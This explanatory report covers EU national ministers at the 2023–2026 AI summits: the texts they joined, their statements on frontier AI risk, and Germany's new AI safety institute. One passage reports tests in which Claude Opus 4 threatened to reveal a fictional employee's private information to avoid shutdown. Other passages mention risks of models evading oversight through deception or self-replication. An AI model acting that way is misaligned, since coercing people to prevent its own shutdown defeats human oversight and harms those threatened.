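# EU national ministers at the AI summits, 2023 to 2026: who attended, what they signed and what they said about frontier AI risk

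## The four summits and what member states signed beside the Commission

The United Kingdom hosted the first of four international summits on artificial intelligence at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The others were in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Every summit produced at least one text that governments joined by name. The European Commission, the European Union's executive arm, joined all of these texts on the Union's behalf. Member states also sent their own ministers and joined in their own names, six of the 27 at Bletchley and all of them in Paris and New Delhi.

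The series began with a narrow subject, frontier AI. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines it as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. The models covered by this definition change as the technology advances. In November 2023 they were "GPT4 and equivalents", according to the roundtable summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

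### The four meetings

Britain convened the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 to identify next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, ministers, companies and researchers held eight roundtables on subjects from biological weapons to loss of human control, and the attending countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders met ten AI companies to discuss testing new models. The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has six EU member states under "Governments": France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. It lists the Commission separately, among multilateral organisations such as the OECD and the United Nations.

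South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. National leaders met online on the first day and ministers met on the second, and each group issued its own text. The hosts treated innovation, inclusivity and safety as equal goals.

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) announced that heads of state and government, companies, researchers, campaigners and artists would attend. The scope was broader than at earlier summits. A preparatory note, the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

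India's AI Impact Summit, the largest of the four, ran for a week in New Delhi and ended on 20 February 2026. The consultancy DGA Group, in *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), counted more than 300,000 registered delegates, over 20 heads of government and 60 ministers. The summit's main themes were the adoption and spread of AI, especially in developing countries. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027.

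### What it meant to sign

None of the summit texts creates a legal duty, and "signed", the usual word for what governments did with them, suggests more than happened. The list under the Bletchley Declaration is headed "The countries represented were", and the UK government (2023) described the 28 countries and the EU as "agreeing" and "endorsing". The Paris list uses "signatory countries" and the New Delhi list "endorsing countries", with no difference in legal weight.

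States could attend a summit without joining its declaration or statement. New Zealand was on the Bletchley guest list but joined the Declaration only on 23 October 2024. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* notes that China took part in the ministers' talks in Seoul, but China does not appear in the ministers' text. The safety testing statement of 2 November 2023 is even weaker evidence of a national commitment, because it is a chair's statement in which Britain set down what the participants in one session had "recognised" and planned.

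A member state and the EU can both appear on the same list because they hold different powers. The EU makes common rules for AI products, chiefly through the AI Act, a binding law that was still being negotiated at the time of the Bletchley summit. National governments keep their own security services and most of their research budgets, and they can set up public bodies to test models. A note under the Bletchley Declaration accounts for this by extending "countries" to international organisations acting within their "legislative or executive competences", meaning the powers their members have given them.

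Under a two-step procedure dating from 2017, the Commission needs the member states' consent before it endorses such a text for the Union. For the Paris summit, the Commission told the Council, where the national governments sit, in November 2024 that it intended to take part and to endorse the results. The Council authorised it to negotiate on 2 December. In January national officials discussed drafts at three meetings and sent written comments, and on 4 February 2025 the Commission submitted a final version. The governments then voted in writing, and all of them were in favour by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Italy attached a reservation about a planned platform for public-interest AI. It wanted to decide later whether to join, because too few details were available.

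The other summits followed the same route, sometimes in a hurry. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2023) shows that the written vote before Bletchley opened on 27 October 2023 and closed three days later, again with every delegation in favour. For Seoul, the Commission asked to merge the two steps because the organisers had been late in telling it which documents they wanted signed. The Council's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) put the decision on the agenda of a ministers' meeting on 21 May, the day the summit opened.

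Governments such as Poland's and Sweden's had no seat at Bletchley but had voted for the Union to endorse the text, so their absence from the list is poor evidence that they doubted it. The wording was largely settled before any minister arrived, so a summit gave ministers a chance to speak and meet people but left little to negotiate in the main text. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), which went to national delegations on 13 February, differs from the published New Delhi Declaration only in small corrections, and its paragraph on security is identical.

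### Which member states joined each text

The table is based on official copies of the texts. For Bletchley and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it uses the British originals. The Seoul texts come from *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The Paris names come from the Prime Minister of Canada's list (2025), which matches the French version in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). The New Delhi names come from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

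| | Bletchley Declaration, Nov 2023 | Safety testing statement, Nov 2023 | Seoul Declaration and annex, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Paris Statement, Feb 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Italy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
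| Spain | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ireland | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The other 21 member states | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

France, Germany and Italy are the three member states in the G7, the group of large advanced economies. The safety testing statement and the Seoul Declaration list the same ten countries, the G7 plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore. The Netherlands and Spain rejoined the signatories for the ministers' text the next day, but Ireland did not. The Seoul texts do not explain why Ireland did not sign, and they include no attendance list that would show whether an Irish minister took part.

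The notable non-signatories in Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom, were both outside the Union. They had not signed the declaration by the closing day and did not immediately explain why, the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder reported in *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

Both countries joined the New Delhi Declaration. Published totals vary because some countries joined late. On 21 February 2026 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 86 countries and two international organisations, a total of 88, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 names because Bangladesh had joined. Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total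 to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's list now has 92, with the addition of Colombia. All 27 member states and the EU were among the original 88.

### How the texts treat severe risk

At Bletchley the governments wrote that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The harm could come from people misusing the models or from developers failing to keep them in line with what humans intend. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They set no limit on what anyone may build and no date for any action except meeting again in 2024.

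The safety testing statement set out a plan to address part of that worry. Its participants wanted new models tested for "potentially harmful capabilities" before and after release, with national security and public safety among the priorities. Companies would remain responsible for testing their own systems. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders also tested models developed in their countries, and they planned to share results where they could do so safely. This directly concerned the EU members involved, since one of the ten companies present, Mistral AI, was French.

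The Seoul Declaration, the leaders' text, is milder. It acknowledges a "broad range of risks" and the particular responsibility of organisations that develop frontier AI, but does not describe any catastrophe. It also notes safety commitments that 16 companies had made at the summit. In the annex, which is about science, leaders backed AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, and wanted the institutes to form an international network.

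A day later, ministers went much further in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which is more specific about danger than any other summit text. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to "non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example through "manipulation and deception, or autonomous replication and adaptation" (copying itself and adjusting to new conditions without human approval). They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain signed the statement.

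The Paris Statement contains no thresholds and does not mention weapons, loss of control or frontier models. Its one paragraph on trust and safety commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits, notes the voluntary commitments launched there, and promises to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". Those risks involve false or manipulated content, which is a real problem but a very different one from biological weapons. Most of the Statement concerns access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration.

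The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" no longer appear in the New Delhi Declaration. In the closest passage, governments agree that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", alongside support for "industry-led voluntary measures". They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks. According to the consultancy DGA Group, it was earlier called the "AI Safety Commons" and was renamed during negotiations. DGA Group also found that weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control came up often at side events but were largely absent from political and industry leaders' public discussions.

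More member states joined the later summit texts, which had less substance. Twenty-one have individually joined only the Paris and New Delhi texts, neither of which is about severe risks from frontier models. The closest these 21 have come to joining a text on those risks was voting in the Council for the EU to endorse the Bletchley declaration. Ireland joined the general warning at Bletchley, but not the detailed one in Seoul.

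### Who came from the other member states

Ireland was the only member state at Bletchley besides Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. It sent Dara Calleary, a minister of state (a post below cabinet rank) responsible for digital affairs. Before the summit, in the Irish government's *Minister Calleary to attend AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park* (2023), Calleary spoke about responsible AI in general and did not mention frontier models or catastrophic harm. The minister believed in the technology's benefits if people develop and use it "in a way that is ethical and person-centred", and saw the summit as a chance to exchange views while work on the AI Act continued.

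Three weeks later a member of parliament, James Lawless, asked for a report on Calleary's trip. The reply in Dáil Éireann (2023), the lower house, describes in unusual detail what a minister did at one of these summits. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, had invited Calleary, and he attended two roundtables, one on the risks of integrating frontier AI into society and one on what the international community should do. He also met the Indian minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar and spoke with the Spanish and British representatives, Carme Artigas and George Freeman.

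The chairs' notes give some idea of what Calleary heard, but they do not show what he argued because they do not attribute views to individuals. Participants in the roundtable on society discussed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", and wanted governments to make better use of existing rules on privacy and liability. Participants in the international roundtable settled on priorities for the following year, including a shared understanding of what frontier systems can do and a coordinated approach to testing them. Calleary listed only those two roundtables, and not the one on loss of control, where participants considered restrictions on some frontier development and possibly even a pause.

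The British chair had described a shared consensus on "the opportunities and risks of AI". In the Irish answer, Calleary used nearly the same sentence but referred to the opportunities and risks "of particular uses of AI". The change may be a drafting accident, but it fits the AI Act as the Commission first proposed it, which sorted systems mainly by what people use them for. It fits less well with a summit about what the most capable models might do in anyone's hands. On frontier AI itself, Calleary only repeated the need for "collaborative action". After returning from the summit, the minister said that the proposed EU laws would help to "tame" as well as "harness" the technology, in Business Post's *'Upskilling' work under way for roles hit by AI*, and called for retraining for people whose jobs it threatens.

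Participants from more than 100 countries came to Paris, and more of the member states sent their leaders. The Journal's *Taoiseach and VP JD Vance among world leaders travelling to Paris* reported that the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, was on his way there, and RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, listed the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, as attending. Finland and Slovenia joined the Statement and were also, with France and Germany, the European founding members of the public-interest AI platform on which Italy had reserved its position.

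Turnout was wider still in New Delhi, where 13 member states from outside the group of five were represented, compared with one at Bletchley. Sweden sent its deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch. The leaders of Croatia, Greece, Slovakia, Estonia and Finland came, and Portugal, Belgium, Ireland, Austria, Cyprus, Latvia and Lithuania sent ministerial delegations.

The Commission was represented at every summit. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, attended Bletchley. The Commission announced that she would take part in the closing session in Paris and that Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen would speak there on trustworthy AI and the code of practice being drawn up under the AI Act. Virkkunen also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration for the EU, but DGA Group heard that the EU withheld its support from specific deliverables that it thought duplicated work at the United Nations.

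The European Commission's announcement of that endorsement, *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), presents frontier AI as something Europe wants to have. Virkkunen launched a Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to develop large European models, and the Commission invited companies and researchers to join an expert forum that would map European work on frontier AI.

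## Germany's ministers and the case against a race to regulate

Germany sent a different cabinet minister to each day of the Bletchley Park summit. Volker Wissing, the minister for digital affairs and transport, attended on 1 November 2023 in a delegation of four. Robert Habeck, the economy minister and vice-chancellor, attended on 2 November in a delegation of twelve. The federal government gave these details in January 2024 in *Internationaler Gipfel und Deklaration zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Bletchley Park* (Bundestag paper 20/10148), its answer to written questions from the opposition party AfD. The government wrote that the labour and research ministries did not attend because their subjects were not the summit's main concern.

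Wissing met other digital ministers, researchers and company representatives, while Habeck stood in for the chancellor in the smaller meeting of leaders. An AFP photograph in The Jordan Times' *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023) shows Habeck beside Kamala Harris, Rishi Sunak and Giorgia Meloni. The digital ministers met again the same day as the leaders, but Benjamin Brake, a head of department in Wissing's ministry, attended in his place.

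Wissing held two talks with American companies that day. He discussed the AI Act, the EU's Digital Services Act for online platforms, and the Hiroshima process with Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. In the Hiroshima process, the G7 countries were drawing up voluntary rules for AI developers. He discussed international governance of AI with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and they agreed on no joint measures. The German government named only the subjects of the talks, so it is not known what Altman or Clegg told Wissing about the dangers of their own models. Habeck held no formal talks with foreign companies.

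### Wissing's argument

Wissing said at the summit that there must be no "competition for the strictest regulation", because it would cause massive economic disadvantages. The AfD members quoted the remark in their question, citing the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, and the government did not dispute it. Wissing's junior minister, Daniela Kluckert, had made a similar point to the Bundestag's digital committee on 15 November 2023. The Bundestag's minutes, *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), record her saying that Germany wanted regulation but also wanted to prevent a "Regulierungswettlauf", a race to regulate.

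Wissing made an economic case for this view in *AI is the Key to European Competitiveness*, an essay written after Germany's 2024 Digital Summit. He cited an estimate by the German Economic Institute that AI could add €330 billion to the German economy in ten years, and argued that overregulation "drives innovation abroad". Although Wissing did not put it this way, that would matter for safety too. If strict rules drove developers out of Europe, the most capable models would still exist, and European governments would have less influence over the people building them. Europe had few developers to lose. Reinhard Brandl, a conservative member of the digital committee, said that 73 per cent of large models were American and 15 per cent Chinese.

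Wissing proposed international standards to avoid one country restricting itself while others did not. He pointed to the G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which more than 50 states and regions had endorsed by the time of his essay. In November 2023 he also wanted standards bodies to regulate AI models, according to Table.Media's *Wissing* (2023).

Finally, the government argued that the AI Act was a product law and that rules should start where risks concretely arise. The same language model can suggest a recipe or rank job applicants, and only the second use can keep someone from getting a job. Anna Christmann, the economy ministry's commissioner for the digital economy, told the committee that the government therefore wanted to separate developing models from applying them. Developers would have to be transparent and provide some general information, but the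 main duties would fall on applications. Germany, France and Italy set out a similar position in a joint paper that month.

This works well for recruitment software but much less well for the dangers that had brought the ministers to Bletchley. Someone who wants a model's help to make a biological weapon will not comply with rules about permitted uses, and only the developer is in a position to find out beforehand that the model can give that help. Loss of control does not require a user with bad intentions. One could say that in these cases the risk "concretely arises" in the model itself, so the German principle would support duties on developers. Wissing accepted part of this, since the G7 code is addressed to developers, but he was reluctant to turn such duties into law.

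Joana Cotar, an independent member of parliament, gave the committee a less generous explanation, which she attributed to Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist whom Britain had chosen to lead an expert panel on AI risk. She said Bengio feared that Germany, France and others would block the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI to protect national champions, such as the German developer Aleph Alpha. Christmann replied that Germany wanted a quick agreement and the best conditions for developers in Europe, though the second aim does little to rebut the charge.

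### Did Germany ask for mandatory tests?

According to a Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung report from Bletchley, cited in the AfD's question, the German government had demanded mandatory safety tests but apparently failed to get them, and companies agreed to state testing only on a voluntary basis. If the report is right, Germany wanted to go further than the summit did, even though Wissing was warning against strictness on the same subject.

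The government neither confirmed nor denied this when AfD members asked which positions its representatives had taken and whether these differed from the Bletchley Declaration. It replied that it stressed the opportunities of AI, supported international rules and standards to reduce the risks, and regarded the summit as a success. It mentioned no demand for tests and named no minister who might have made one.

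Two weeks after the summit, Catarina dos Santos-Wintz, a conservative, had asked in committee whether the government was dissatisfied with anything in the conference apart from the limited attention to opportunities. The question should have brought up the demand, but Kluckert offered no other complaint. She also said that the EU had collected the European positions on the declaration and negotiated with the other countries, so a German demand about the text would have gone through the EU.

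Habeck is more likely to have made such a demand, if anyone did, because he attended the leaders' meeting, where testing was on the agenda. But this is a guess based on the timetable. The claim remains unconfirmed, and it is weak evidence that Germany ever favoured compulsory testing.

There is also little sign of a quarrel between the ministers, although Wissing was then a liberal and Habeck a Green. Before the summit, Wissing's officials had worked to get the benefits of AI included. The digital ministers held a session on those benefits on the second day, in which Germany stressed health care. Habeck pressed for the leaders' summary to mention opportunities at the start. Christmann called this "a clear line of the federal government".

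Habeck raised one question about frontier risk that Wissing is not known to have raised. Daniela Brönstrup, the official who accompanied him, told the committee that he had brought up open-source models, which anyone can download and change, because openness has advantages but can also give attackers a way in. She said the scientists in the room disagreed strongly, and the question went to Bengio's panel. The question is serious for the most capable models because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. Brönstrup was paraphrasing, however, and the minutes do not record which side Habeck took.

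German officials were otherwise a little impatient with the summit's subject. Brake told the committee that the summit had focused heavily on risks, including some that might be much further in the future. Christmann thought the attention to frontier AI was important because more was still to come, but she wanted governments to watch the effects of existing models just as closely.

### From Seoul to New Delhi

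In January 2024 the government said it would decide whether to attend the next summits once it was invited. Its later reply to the AfD, Bundesregierung (2025), briefly describes the summits but does not name Germany's representatives in Seoul or Paris or report what they said.

According to that reply, Germany saw value in the summit texts because their contents can end up in binding rules, as the OECD's definition of AI did in the AI Act. The AfD had also asked about national laws against AI models that change their own code, and about a moratorium on developing such models. The government planned no national rules for models because the AI Act already covered them. The Act puts extra duties on models with systemic risk, including those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. In 2023 German officials had wanted only light duties on the development of models, but by July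 2025 the government was citing the EU's rules for developers as the reason Germany needed none of its own.

Karsten Wildberger, who became digital minister in a new government in 2025, represented Germany in New Delhi in February 2026. He brought executives from carmakers, software companies and AI start-ups, and Germany had its own pavilion. On 18 February he and his Indian counterpart, Ashwini Vaishnaw, launched the India-Germany AI Pact. Wildberger's ministry, in BMDS's *Deutschland und Indien schließen Pakt für KI* (2026), lists six fields of cooperation:

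- AI for industry and medium-sized companies, especially in mobility, energy, health, agriculture and manufacturing
- trustworthy and ethical AI, including exchanges on the AI Act and India's national AI programme
- talent, skills and the movement of skilled workers
- research, innovation and infrastructure, including computing capacity and models for particular sectors
- AI in public administration and for social purposes
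- coordination in international forums, such as the AI summits

Frontier models do not appear in any of the pact's fields. The second field comes closest, covering transparency, risk management and responsible development in the English joint text, "while avoiding unnecessary and restrictive regulatory frameworks" that could hold back innovation and growth. That wording is close to Wissing's own position. The sixth field might also have given the two governments a place to discuss severe risks, but it appears only in the German press release. The sixth heading of the English text is "Implementation and Next Steps". The two ministries would carry out the pact through a digital dialogue that began in 2017.

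Wildberger told the Indian news agency ANI that the New Delhi summit's topics had been "spot on about safety, accessibility and openness", according to Lokmat Times' *India-Germany AI Pact will accelerate future collaboration, says German Minister* (2026). He gave no example of a safety topic, and the word "safety" does not appear in the summit's declaration. He spoke more specifically about sovereignty and the need for alternatives in AI technology. He also praised the Indians' "enthusiasm and will to shape the future" in the German news agency dpa's report, *Greater AI cooperation with India* (2026).

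A month later, Wildberger made Wissing's argument in a Bundestag speech on implementing the AI Act (Wildberger, 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger*). He described a young founder from Munich whose AI made production processes up to 20 per cent more efficient. He said her first customer was a company in the United States, where the legal framework was faster and the product easier to introduce, and that this "must not happen to us".

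### The safety institute Germany had not planned

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. When an AfD member asked in committee whether Germany would found one, Kluckert said that none was planned. The government answered less bluntly in writing two months later, saying that it was following the British and American announcements and that with the AI Act it was pursuing its own approach to regulating and supervising AI within the EU. The AfD had also asked which existing German body could do the work of such an institute, but the government did not name one.

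The answer treated a law as an alternative to an institute, but they have different functions. A law can oblige a developer to assess a model, but a government still needs people who can test the model themselves to know whether the assessment is sound. The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, while Germany's ministers and security services had no comparable source of advice.

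Four months after that answer, Germany joined the Seoul annex supporting such institutes, but it did not set one up for another two years. Fox and Leicht (2025), in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, complained that only Germany and Italy were still outside the international network, presumably counting only the ten countries that had joined the Seoul Declaration. Fox and Leicht work for Kira, a German think tank that was campaigning for an institute.

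In July 2025, the German government replied to an AfD inquiry about tests in which Claude Opus 4, a model from the American company Anthropic, threatened to reveal a fictional employee's private information to prevent its own shutdown. The press had covered the tests two months earlier. The government said it had no further information about them and cited the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio's panel, as one of its sources on general-purpose models.

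Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, seems to have changed the government's mind. In 2026 Anthropic warned that the model could uncover weaknesses in operating systems, and delayed its release. The German government had no access to it at first (DPA, *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, 2026). A public debate followed about whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system (Wählisch, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, 2026).

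Even Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital companies, wanted an institute. In *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), it argued that the government lacked an adequate picture of what frontier models could do. It wanted the institute to have at least €100 million for its first two years, to research cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation, and to have no power to regulate. Companies that feared strict rules could therefore support it without changing their minds about regulation.

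Germany's National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, approved the institute on 8 June 2026. Wildberger said the next day that it should bring together "top expertise from world-leading experts" and quickly test new models such as Mythos, following Britain's example. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes the decision as carrying out the commitment Germany had made in Seoul. The decision does formally fulfil that commitment, but its timing suggests that Mythos prompted it more than the commitment did.

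The institute formally started in Berlin on 31 August, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). So far it is a virtual body with staff from the Federal Office for Information Security, which handles cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency, which handles safety more broadly. Its permanent home, its legal form and the range of dangers it would study were still undecided. Pralle and colleagues read the June decision as mainly about cybersecurity, while outside proposals would add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and loss of control. Loss of control is already part of the institute's work to some extent, according to the business promotion agency Invest in Berlin, which also reports that the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, stressed that AI has to stay controllable.

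Wildberger went much further within days of the launch. On 3 September 2026, after incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), he called for international oversight of AI modelled on that of nuclear technology. "The risks are real," he said, according to *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026) on the website FinanzNachrichten. Neither Wissing nor Habeck is on record as proposing anything similar.

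The proposal is consistent with one part of Wissing's argument, because a country loses no advantage by accepting rules that also bind its competitors. It fits less well with the idea that law should deal mainly with applications. Nuclear inspectors check materials and plants before anyone has misused them, so an AI authority on that model would have to examine how companies build and keep their most capable systems. By the end of the month there had been more incidents with autonomous AI, and Wildberger again warned of the risks and demanded more safety from AI companies, according to *Wildberger fordert mehr Sicherheit von KI-Unternehmen* (2026).

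## French and Italian ministers and the case for innovating first

Bruno Le Maire, France's economy and finance minister, told reporters at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit, that innovation had to come before regulation. His view was close to Volker Wissing's, though Wissing's warning was about a race to regulate. By contrast, Italy's enterprise minister, Adolfo Urso, wanted binding rules for complex AI systems, and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni warned that criminals could use language models to produce weapons.

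### Le Maire's argument

Le Maire said Europe needed its "own artificial intelligence built on the local model", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit not the place for human rights, says French finance minister*. He wanted rules graded by risk and friendly to innovation, so that a "European OpenAI" could emerge. In remarks reported by CSActu, he added that EU countries would have to pool their skills and technologies and invest faster to keep competing with the United States and China. The CSActu account is unsigned and reads like a machine translation, so its wording is less reliable than its gist.

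Le Maire also warned against AI becoming concentrated in a few private companies in a few countries, which he thought incompatible with the interests of citizens and states. His argument was therefore about more than economic growth. If every leading developer is foreign, European governments depend on foreign companies both for the technology and for information about its dangers. A successful European developer would reduce that dependence, but it would also add a competitor building the most capable models, and someone would have to oversee it from the start.

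He said that "nobody really knows what the risks on the longer term might be," and concluded that companies and states should think about regulation together and put its "first pillars" in place. In a French press release quoted by Fox News, he accepted that some developments and uses of AI posed security risks, and called international cooperation the best way to deal with them.

Still, uncertainty about the risks is a weak reason to put innovation first. A government can watch how disinformation or job losses develop and adjust its rules as it learns. But if a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, rules introduced after its release may be too late, especially if people can download the model. Le Maire partly avoided this problem by saying that, until the summit in France, governments should focus on short-term risks such as disinformation, the effect on employment and the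 concentration of the technology in a few companies. His examples did not include biological weapons or loss of control, which ministers and researchers had discussed the day before.

### China and the human rights question

Le Maire defended Britain's decision to invite China. When a reporter asked whether governments could coordinate with Beijing despite its human rights record, he replied, "It depends if you want to be efficient or not." He thought excluding China from talks on what might be the most significant technological revolution in decades would be a mistake, and said France had always wanted to keep the door open.

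The argument applies well to frontier risk, because a dangerous model built in China could harm Europeans as easily as one built in California. But while China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, it was not among the countries in the safety testing statement, which France joined on the day Le Maire spoke.

The Declaration recognises that the protection of human rights "needs to be addressed". Computer Weekly asked how seriously anyone should take the text's commitments on human rights when some of the signatories had poor records. Le Maire answered that the summit was "not the right place" to argue over the records of particular governments, and that its key purpose was to define fair regulation that avoided the most significant risks. He added that all European countries fully respected the rule of law and human rights.

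Le Maire had reason to keep the subjects apart. A government that uses AI to watch its own citizens may still be a reliable partner in preventing a biological attack, and a quarrel about surveillance could end that cooperation. But he did not answer the reporter's question about whether a promise in the text meant anything. Computer Weekly pointed out that campaigners and official bodies had also criticised the records of signatories other than China, including Turkey, Saudi Arabia, the United States and the EU itself.

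### Barrot's reasons for hosting a summit

France announced around the time of Bletchley that it would host a later summit. Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister delegate for digital affairs (a junior post in Le Maire's ministry), said in the same press release that the British summit was an opportunity to develop international cooperation on security, "a crucial issue for the years to come", and that it was therefore natural for France to host the next one. He also described France as a European leader in developing AI.

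It is unconfirmed whether Barrot went to Bletchley himself. Piquard (2023) mentioned him in Le Monde a week before the summit, in a passage about whether the British, EU and G7 approaches to AI complemented or hindered one another. Neither that article nor his comment in the press release shows that he attended.

Barrot's reason was the original subject of the summits, which some people in France already found too narrow. Four days after Bletchley, the French think tank IRIS published a commentary, *Bletchley Park AI Summit* (2023), which noted that the organisers had chosen to focus on the most extreme risks of frontier models. The commentary argued that many other issues needed attention, above all models' general unreliability and their use for manipulation.

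### How France changed the agenda

President Emmanuel Macron joined the leaders' session of the Seoul summit by video from the Élysée Palace on 21 May 2024. *Macron announces new investments in tech* (Davies, 2024) reports that he promised, in a speech at the palace to technology leaders and politicians, that Paris would become the "city of artificial intelligence". *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024) lists France among the countries at the ministers' session in Seoul the next day. Neither this list nor the official one in *AI Seoul Summit* (UK government, 2024) names the countries' representatives, so who represented France that day is unconfirmed.

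The French hosts had already decided to give safety less prominence. French officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, that it would be only one of five topics in Paris. In CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson expected it to shrink further, perhaps to part of the discussion on governance, because Macron had recently described a French "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance. Trust in AI ultimately remained one of the five topics.

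France sought to widen the agenda "beyond risks", its foreign ministry wrote after the summit in the French foreign ministry's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The ministry grouped about 60 results under three aims:

- To give everyone access to AI, France launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest projects with an initial €400 million. Its possible projects include AI safety tools and protecting children.
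- To make AI sustainable, it started a coalition with two UN agencies that had about 140 partners, among them 37 large companies and 14 countries.
- To strengthen international governance, it held an informal ministerial meeting of the 44 members of the Global Partnership on AI and mapped the bodies already at work in the field.

None of the three aims is about severe risks from frontier models. In its general position, however, the ministry wrote that AI raised important safety questions, from anticipating "the most extreme risks" to visible abuses such as deepfakes and fraud, and called for ambitious international action on trust.

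Investment was much more prominent. The ministry counted 468 business leaders and 28 heads of state and government at the summit, and reported more than €109 billion in planned investment in France, including €50 billion from MGX, an Emirati investment company. Landi (2025) reported in *'Long live AI'* that Macron used the meeting to urge AI companies to come to France rather than to Britain, the United States or China. Le Maire had asked in 2023 for faster investment and competitive European companies, and the French summit promoted both.

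### Who spoke in Paris

Macron closed the first day, 10 February 2025, with a speech. In the text published by Vie publique, a French government website, he said the summit expressed France's belief in progress. He linked it to the venue, the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall completed in 1900 at a time of great industrial advances.

The best-known French remark about risk came from an official, Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit. She said at the opening that it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world", according to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). She did not say in that sentence which fears she considered science fiction. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) records that five days earlier she discussed the summit with members of the French parliament, at a round table with a Google executive and a foreign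 ministry adviser.

Clara Chappaz, then minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, appeared before the parliament's foreign affairs committee after the summit, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44*. It is unconfirmed whether she or any other French minister spoke about catastrophic risk at the summit.

### The dispute over the move away from safety

Before the summit, the Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote to the French hosts recommending that the summit begin building a flexible and effective international structure for regulating AI. It argued that France was well placed to lead because of its long experience with international standards, dating back to the metric system. The institute thought such regulation would enable innovation and prosperity, whereas Le Maire wanted innovation to come before regulation.

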